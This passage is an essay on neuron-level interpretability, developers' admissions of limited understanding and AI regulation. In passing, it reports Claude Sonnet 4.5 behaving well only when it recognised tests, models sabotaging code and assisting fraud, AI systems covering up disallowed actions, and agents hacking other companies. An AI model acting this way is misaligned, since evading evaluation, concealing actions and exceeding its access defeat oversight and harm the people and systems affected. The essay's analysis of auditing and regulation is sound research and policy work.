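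| Coverage | Every neuron | Preliminary audits |

Counting whole neurons instead of poles makes the least difference. If 10 per cent of poles fail the test, between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. So 80 to 90 per cent of neurons would pass on both poles.

The criterion probably matters far more. The explanation of the GPT-2 neuron for doing things correctly or properly scored 0.42, which failed OpenAI's criterion, but the neuron might well count as having one main job under Cammarata's. In Anthropic's 2022 work on activation functions, people who looked quickly at the neurons of an ordinary language model found a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of them. So a lenient criterion could give a much higher figure than 1.7 per cent even for older models.

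The subject model may also account for much of the change. The 2022 figure rose to 60 per cent when Anthropic changed the activation function, and the retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture can have an even larger effect. But a modern subject model does not guarantee good scores. EleutherAI's explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored barely better than random ones in 2024, while Transluce got good scores that year on the chat version of the same model. The two groups used different explainers and different tests, and either difference could be responsible for the gap.

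Better explainers help, since picking the best of 25 descriptions raises scores. They may have had less room to raise scores on GPT-2, where human explanations averaged only 0.18. However, the people who wrote those explanations did not have agents that could run hundreds of experiments on a neuron.

Cammarata acknowledges that the threshold for weak activations changes his estimate. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Whether that counts as one job or several depends on the researcher's cutoff. Errors can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". Their tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata gave a single number partly because early reviewers felt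 lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would take 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and 500 from Qwen3-32B, then have both the 2023 explainer and the new agents describe all of them. They would score every description by both the old and the new criterion, using the same kinds of text and several thresholds for weak activations. Judges would not know which model a neuron came from or which explainer described it. If 80 per cent of GPT-2's neurons passed the new criterion with the new agents, the subject model would explain little of the change, but if only 20 per cent did, it would explain most of it. With 500 neurons, the margin of error around 90 per cent would be less than 3 points. Researchers should also test random directions and a model with scrambled weights in the same way, because sparse autoencoder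 features from random models had scored surprisingly well on older tests.

### What the companion paper measured

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

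The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, because the model seems to depend mostly on them.

Besides looking at the texts that activate a neuron, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model caused each strong activation and which later parts used it. They then grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Activations on texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way for both. Grouping activations this way may define a neuron's function better, but it is another reason the results are hard to compare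 with those from 2023.

Agents then wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested. A judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the passages where it did not activate were random texts, which even a vague description can often rule out. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones. This undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage from disabling the neuron. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a badly wrong description.

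Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a few functions, which a short description can capture.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels, although these prompts look unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. Transluce's description of the "John" neuron does not mention "John", so a label based only on what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does.

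### Whether this amounts to understanding the model

The companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Gemma 3 27B needs nearly as many neurons for one token as GPT-2 XL has in total. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, nobody could read that many labels to find out why the model chose a word.

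Goodfire's test kept 7.8 per cent of the active neurons in the experts it pruned, but it left untouched one expert that is active on every token. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

A particular behaviour can involve far fewer neurons, as in subject-verb agreement. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions cover what neurons represent, not how the model reaches a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can understand parts of the mechanism,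 but no single label explains the answer.

Neurons can still be useful without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models by changing their neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden.

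Predicting what a model will do in a new situation is harder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and that explanations should be tested on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders failed a similar test when Claude Opus 4.8 used them to try to predict how changes to a prompt would affect other models. The same test would show whether descriptions of neurons do any better.

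## What developers have said about the limits of their understanding, 2023 to 2026

Developers have often admitted that they do not understand their own models, but they have not always meant the same thing. On 9 May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced their explanations of GPT-2's neurons by writing that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited". "They" meant language models in general, including the models OpenAI was selling. Bills and colleagues were writing only about internal workings, and were worried that a model's outputs might not reveal deception.

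### Amodei's essay and the 2027 target

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much fuller admission on 24 April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. The words "specific or precise" are important because developers do choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. Amodei compared this to growing a plant, where a gardener picks the species and the trellis but can't predict the exact shape.

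He also believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3 per cent of that total at most. Nearly two thirds of the features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were dead, so the real share may have been closer to 1 per cent.

Amodei argued that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because they don't understand the mechanisms that could produce it. He was particularly concerned that models might deceive people or seek power. He wrote that asking a model about this is unreliable, much like asking people whether they are terrorists. He knew of no solid evidence of either tendency in realistic conditions, but this did not reassure him, because researchers had no way to catch a model thinking such thoughts.

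In the essay, Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". A tool can detect a problem without explaining the rest of the model, so the title of Gülen's news report on the essay, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025), overstates the goal.

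By December 2026, published results were still well short of Anthropic's goal. Without access to the training data, auditing agents equipped with natural language autoencoders found a planted motive at most 15 per cent of the time. But this was a single, difficult test. Amodei also did not define "most" or "reliably", so people may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal.

The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page listing its interpretability research, contains a broader version of the admission: "nobody really knows how they work internally". The line is undated, but by November 2025 the page listed dozens of research results below it, including studies that trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Anthropic therefore probably meant that nobody can explain a whole model, not that nobody knows anything about the inside of one.

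### Google DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues called their new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers using it choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that can stand in for it (a proxy task), and try the simplest methods first.

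One reason was the team's disappointment with the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that had become important, such as large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The team also thought it had wasted time in 2024 by judging sparse autoencoders on reconstruction error instead of on how useful they were. Newer models had also started to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, which made it possible to study that behaviour directly.

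Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Researchers led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey measured how Sonnet's activations differed between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user. They subtracted this difference from its activations during the tests, which partly suppressed its awareness of them, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless in this case.

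Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt "far out of reach", and listed several obstacles:

- Superposition mixes concepts together, sometimes across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away.
- Models increasingly use tools and work over many turns, so a single pass through the network is only part of the computation.
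- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing.

If Cammarata's findings of October 2026 hold up, researchers could read neurons directly, without an autoencoder, which would weaken the first two obstacles but would not remove the other two.

The team wrote that the old goal might still work with time and investment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, was more pessimistic and called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Some comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed with the change of course. One commenter argued that people who make the most important discoveries can rarely say in advance what those discoveries will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. Another, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome had been entirely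 foreseeable.

### September 2026: Altman, Hubinger and Pachocki

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark was about AI's consequences, and it could be true even if OpenAI were able to explain every neuron in its models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted it in a column about companies that do not fully understand their creations, where readers could easily take it as being about a model's internals.

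On the same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He expected auditors to need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Nine months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he had judged most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. These statements are compatible, because a model can become harder to audit without becoming less aligned.

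Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* within the following week. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He argues that as models become smarter, they work in environments less and less like those they were trained in. The values they learned may not carry over, and "it can be hard for us to be sure how they will act". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also published a post about its research progress, in which it stressed that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. If Pachocki is right, those people may have to decide without being sure how a system will behave.

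### Anthropic turns to present safety work

Anthropic announced its own change of strategy on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction.

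Nanda and colleagues had emphasised that progress was slow, whereas Lindsey emphasised that the need was urgent. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write, which may become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

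Lindsey also cites incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete theory of the network. These incidents make Amodei's 2025 remark about the lack of real-world evidence look dated, although a cover-up does not by itself show that a model has a general inclination to deceive people to gain power.

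The new priorities arguably suit Anthropic's 2027 goal better than the old ones did, because that goal was to detect problems rather than explain everything.

### Mechanism, prediction and hidden aims

The statements about models themselves contain three different admissions. A blank in this table means only that the quoted statement was mainly about something else:

| Date | Speaker | Mechanism not understood | Behaviour hard to predict | Hidden aims hard to rule out |
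|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Bills and colleagues | Yes | | Yes |
| April 2025 | Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By November 2025 | Anthropic | Yes | | |
| December 2025 | Nanda and colleagues | Yes | | |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | | | Yes |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | | Yes | |
| December 2026 | Lindsey | | | Yes |

None of these admissions implies the others. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere but cannot forecast the weather two months ahead, and dog owners can often predict what their dogs will do without knowing any neuroscience. Hidden aims are especially difficult because they may affect behaviour only rarely. If a model behaves as intended in all but one situation in a million, its developer's predictions will seem accurate until that situation arises.

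Amodei argues that developers cannot predict what a model will do without understanding its mechanism, and so find it hard to rule out hidden aims. The Sonnet 4.5 case weakens this argument, since a crude method exposed misaligned behaviour without revealing much about the mechanism. But the method could not show that the 8 per cent was all there was to find, and Amodei's argument is stronger when a developer needs that assurance.

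### Reasons for admitting ignorance

Companies don't usually advertise how little they understand their products, so it is reasonable to ask what developers gain from doing so. Some of the admissions look candid. The Stanford audit and later tests support the claim that explanations of models are incomplete and often wrong. Nanda and colleagues also wrote that they had made significant tactical errors in their research. A commenter on their post thanked Nanda for this and remarked that most people change course quietly.

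Other admissions are also requests for resources. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability and advertised jobs on Anthropic's team. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. In January 2026, Fortune described a later essay of his as partly a very long marketing message, because the safety measures he recommends also make Anthropic's models more reliable for businesses. Fortune said this did not make him insincere.

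Optimists such as Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, can have commercial interests too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An interpretability company benefits if customers believe that models are poorly understood and that its tools can fix this.

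The evidence that developers use these admissions to limit their responsibility is weaker. Saying "nobody really knows" does attribute the ignorance to the whole industry, which could make a failure look like nobody's fault. Amodei also argued against requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because the field was too immature to make clear what such a law should require. This is convenient for Anthropic, but the argument is reasonable because existing tests of explanations can be badly misleading. He also supported requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. An admission can also increase a company's responsibility, because a developer that has publicly said it cannot rule out harmful behaviour will find it harder to claim surprise later.

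### Whether models are black boxes

In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026), who describes himself as an armchair researcher, argues that the phrase "black box" exaggerates the problem. He was responding to a physicist's slide at a university event, which stated that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands how they work. Henry agrees that no one fully understands them. But he argues that a model is a black box only to people limited to sending it text and reading its replies, since anyone with the weights can read its internal state layer by layer, switch off a direction and see what changes.

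Henry compares this with the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, but nobody calls the worm a black box. He is right that developers have far better access to their models than the phrase implies. In this respect, Amodei's "totally ignorant" is also too strong, since his own essay describes many features and circuits that Anthropic had found. But if biologists still disagree about 302 neurons after four decades, access alone will not soon explain a language model that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

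People who use Claude or GPT-6 through a website can't inspect the model's internals, so they have to rely on what the developer tells them.

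## Why limited understanding matters for regulation

Regulators are in much the same position as those users unless a law gives them access to a model, and even then they would be examining something its developer does not fully understand. People who want special rules for AI often start from this fact. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers cannot explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings.
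2. They therefore have to base claims about its safety on tests of what it does.
3. Tests cover only a few of the situations a model will meet, and the model may recognise them as tests.
4. Developers therefore cannot give the assurance that people expect from the makers of other hazardous products.

The first three steps need qualifying but are mostly sound. The conclusion is harder to assess because industries give very different kinds of assurance.

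### How far the argument holds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for safety, supports the claim that developers cannot explain their models. Current methods do not fully explain many behaviours, work less well when conditions change and are hard to apply to the largest models. Researchers have explained some particular behaviours, such as how Llama names a state's capital, but this gives a regulator no assurance about what a model will do if it has access to a company's servers.

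In 2023, developers' public claims about safety rested mainly on how their models behaved. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. He added that outside experts had helped look for problems, and that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99 per cent of the time. At that rate, GPT-4 could still comply with thousands of such requests if users made a million of them.

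Developers now use a wider range of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop many attempts to do harm. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from a model it does not understand by limiting what the model can do. But to support these claims, Anthropic still has to test what its models can do unnoticed and how often its monitoring catches them.

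Some simple statistics show how little a clean test record can prove. If a model misbehaves in a share p of situations, the probability that n independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives approximately

p = 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day.

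Even this calculation is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting by its organiser, the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions evaluations that use only a fraction of the computation available to a model in real use. Such tests could underestimate what the model can do.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) observed leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, but warned that their checks could not rule out subtle awareness of the evaluation. Such awareness could make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in reality, because a model might behave worse if it thinks a scenario is fictional. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility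 that awareness of evaluations is more common than the company believes.

A test result can also go out of date. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a proof by Bakman and others that a model can pass every test of its behaviour and still become severely misaligned after a single, apparently harmless training step. The proof shows only that such models are possible, but it gives regulators a reason to require new tests when a developer updates a model, instead of relying on those done before its first release.

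### Medicines and aircraft

A common reply is that regulators license medicines without knowing how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still debate its mechanism. Regulators look for trial evidence that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, then keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. If this is enough for medicines, the argument goes, not knowing how a model works cannot by itself be a reason to keep it off the market.

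Trials of medicines have the same statistical limits as tests of AI. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, but it will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000.

Unlike a drug, a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A drug's composition stays the same after approval, and doctors prescribe it at known doses for a limited number of conditions. A general-purpose language model has no such limits on its use, and its behaviour can change when a customer adds new instructions or connects it to new tools. The same flaw may also be present in millions of conversations at once, whereas a drug's rare side effects usually depend on something about the individual patient.

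AI developers have some advantages over drug companies. They can test a model in the same situation thousands of times, or change one word and see what happens, neither of which is possible with a patient. They can also withdraw a model from every user within minutes if they have not released its weights.

Aircraft are a better comparison for the most serious failures. Under European and American safety rules, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead analyse how each component can fail and how failures could combine. The analysis can be wrong, as Boeing's was for the 737 MAX, but it is possible only because engineers know what the components do. AI developers do not know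 their models this well.

The argument from limited understanding is weak for ordinary errors, such as occasional bad cooking advice, because tests and user complaints can measure them well enough. It is much stronger for rare behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, because no practical number of tests could rule that behaviour out and waiting for reports of harm is unacceptable. Its strength for a particular model depends on whether that model is capable of causing a catastrophe.

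### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a week after OpenAI published its neuron explanations, Sam Altman testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee. His written testimony did not mention the neuron work or that OpenAI considered its own understanding of language models very limited.

Altman acknowledged that OpenAI "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure of the technology", which he attributed largely to people directing the systems. Another reason was OpenAI's limited understanding of how GPT-4 worked. Even if the company had known every instruction users would give GPT-4, it could not have worked out its responses from the model's internals.

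According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened the hearing by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that imitated his voice. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose its themes, and it replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. Blumenthal called this apparent reasoning "pretty impressive". The answer was plausible, but neither he nor OpenAI could tell whether it described what had actually produced the remarks.

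The participants proposed different kinds of rules, none of which depended on anyone being able to explain a model's internals. Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted companies to be liable for harm, and suggested restricting or banning the most dangerous uses. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

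### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, must make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. If the system gives a loan applicant a score of 620, the bank needs to know what that score means, how reliable it is and when not to trust it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to know which neurons produced it.

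The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms them. The bank would have to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, such as the applicant's income and missed payments. It could check whether income mattered by changing the figure and running the system again, which would test the system's behaviour without requiring access to its internals.

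Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested each model, including their design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". That phrase more plausibly refers to the important settings than to the model's billions of individual weights, because it appears among requirements about design and training, and nobody can explain every weight. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and evaluate their models, including by trying to make them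 misbehave. A developer can meet these further duties without a complete account of how its model works.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers could identify many such cases from records of what a model did, but if the deception left no obvious trace there, they might never know they had something to report.

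New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and like that law it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires developers to explain how their models work internally.

The federal government has intervened in releases without a law of this kind. In mid-2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about cyberattacks. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating such capabilities.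 Outsiders therefore cannot check how the government decides whether a model is safe enough.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up mandatory evaluations for developers and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Transformer's account doesn't mention any requirement that developers explain how their models work internally.

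### If developers had to explain a model before release

A legislator might want these laws to forbid developers to release a model until they can explain it. For example, a 2023 law could have used OpenAI's new measure to require an explanation with a score of 0.8 or higher for at least 90 per cent of a model's neurons.

GPT-2 XL would have fallen far short, because only about 0.3 per cent of its neurons reached that score. But by 2023 people had been using GPT-2 for years, and it was not dangerous. The rule would have measured how hard its neurons were to describe, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

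The choice of metric would also decide which models pass. The thresholds below are invented, but the results are real ones from OpenAI, EleutherAI and Transluce:

| Model | Parts explained | Test | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Neurons | OpenAI's explanation score | 90% of neurons score at least 0.8 | 0.3% | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | Fuzzing | Median of 0.8 | 0.55 | Fail |
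| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoencoder features | Fuzzing | Median of 0.8 | 0.81 | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Simulation by Transluce's own simulator | Average of 0.5 | 0.61 | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Simulation by Llama 3.1 70B | Average of 0.5 | 0.38 | Fail |

At the same threshold, Llama 3.1 8B fails if the rule is about neurons and passes if it is about features. The last two rows use the same descriptions and differ only in the simulator. Cammarata's criterion would change the result again. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, so whether it passed a rule requiring 90 per cent could depend on a few borderline judgements about what counts as one job.

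A developer would naturally submit its most favourable results. It could train several autoencoders and choose the one with the best scores, or have a language model reword each explanation until it passed. The rule might help if developers responded by building models that were easier to interpret, for example by choosing a different activation function, but changing the explanations would usually take much less work. High scores would not prove that the model had learned anything either, because features from models with random weights can also get good fuzzing scores.

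Even a law that required accurate explanations of 99.9 per cent of a model's neurons could leave a whole behaviour unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so its developer would not have to explain 458 of them. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons are enough for Llama's subject-verb agreement, and all of these could be among the 458. Nobody knows how many neurons a disposition to deceive would need, but a legislator could not assume that it would need more than 458.

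The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics. It proposes five criteria for judging them: whether they attribute behaviour to the right parts, how complete they are, how stable their results are, whether interventions confirm them, and whether people can understand them. Using several measures would make a rule harder to game, but legislators would still have to decide how much weight to give each one and what level is safe.

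A more useful rule might test what developers can do with their explanations. An independent body could plant hidden motives in copies of a model and ask the developer's auditors to find them. This would measure an ability that matters for safety, and a fluent but false explanation would not help the auditors pass. But in Anthropic's test of this kind, auditing agents without the training data succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. A law requiring a 50 per cent success rate under those conditions would prevent the release of any model whose developer had no better auditing methods. Success at finding planted motives also might not carry over to motives that arise by themselves.

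### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can judge a model's risks without fully understanding the model. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training.

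Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Judging a system by its capabilities is sensible when nobody fully understands it, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is relatively safe whatever its aims. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. The case for safety will then have to depend more on alignment and safeguards, where the reviewers found the evidence less convincing.

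Jurkovic and colleagues also based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. The risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, but this cannot replace outside scrutiny because Claude is one of the models whose trustworthiness is in question.

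METR had reached similarly mixed conclusions before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found some of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. Its confidence depended partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release could not have had it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate February risk report and found that its section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion.

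Giving outside reviewers more access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, as they do with a developer's own report.

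On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and it gave them company hardware and a place to work. This expanded access came too late for Jurkovic and colleagues to use in their review, which appeared on 20 October. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the six staff members' risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

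Dario Amodei compared this kind of arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing mainly that METR is not independent. METR accepts free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. It also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

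Gyges goes further and suggests the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's blunt criticism in October is evidence that METR does more than approve what Anthropic tells it. But the objection that METR lacks authority still holds, because it can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

### What people conclude

At the 2023 hearing, IBM argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Under this approach, a bank that discriminates against applicants would face the same penalty whether it relied on a language model, a formula or a prejudiced manager. This avoids the problem of limited understanding, because a regulator can examine the bank's decisions without looking inside the model. IBM still wanted transparency and impact assessments for high-risk uses.

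Rules about how models are used cover less when a model causes harm before anyone has put it to use. In the summer of 2026, Hiscott and colleagues reported that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. No customer was using these agents in a high-risk field, so rules for customers would not have helped. Existing laws on computer crime and negligence might apply, but they were written for people who know what their tools are doing.

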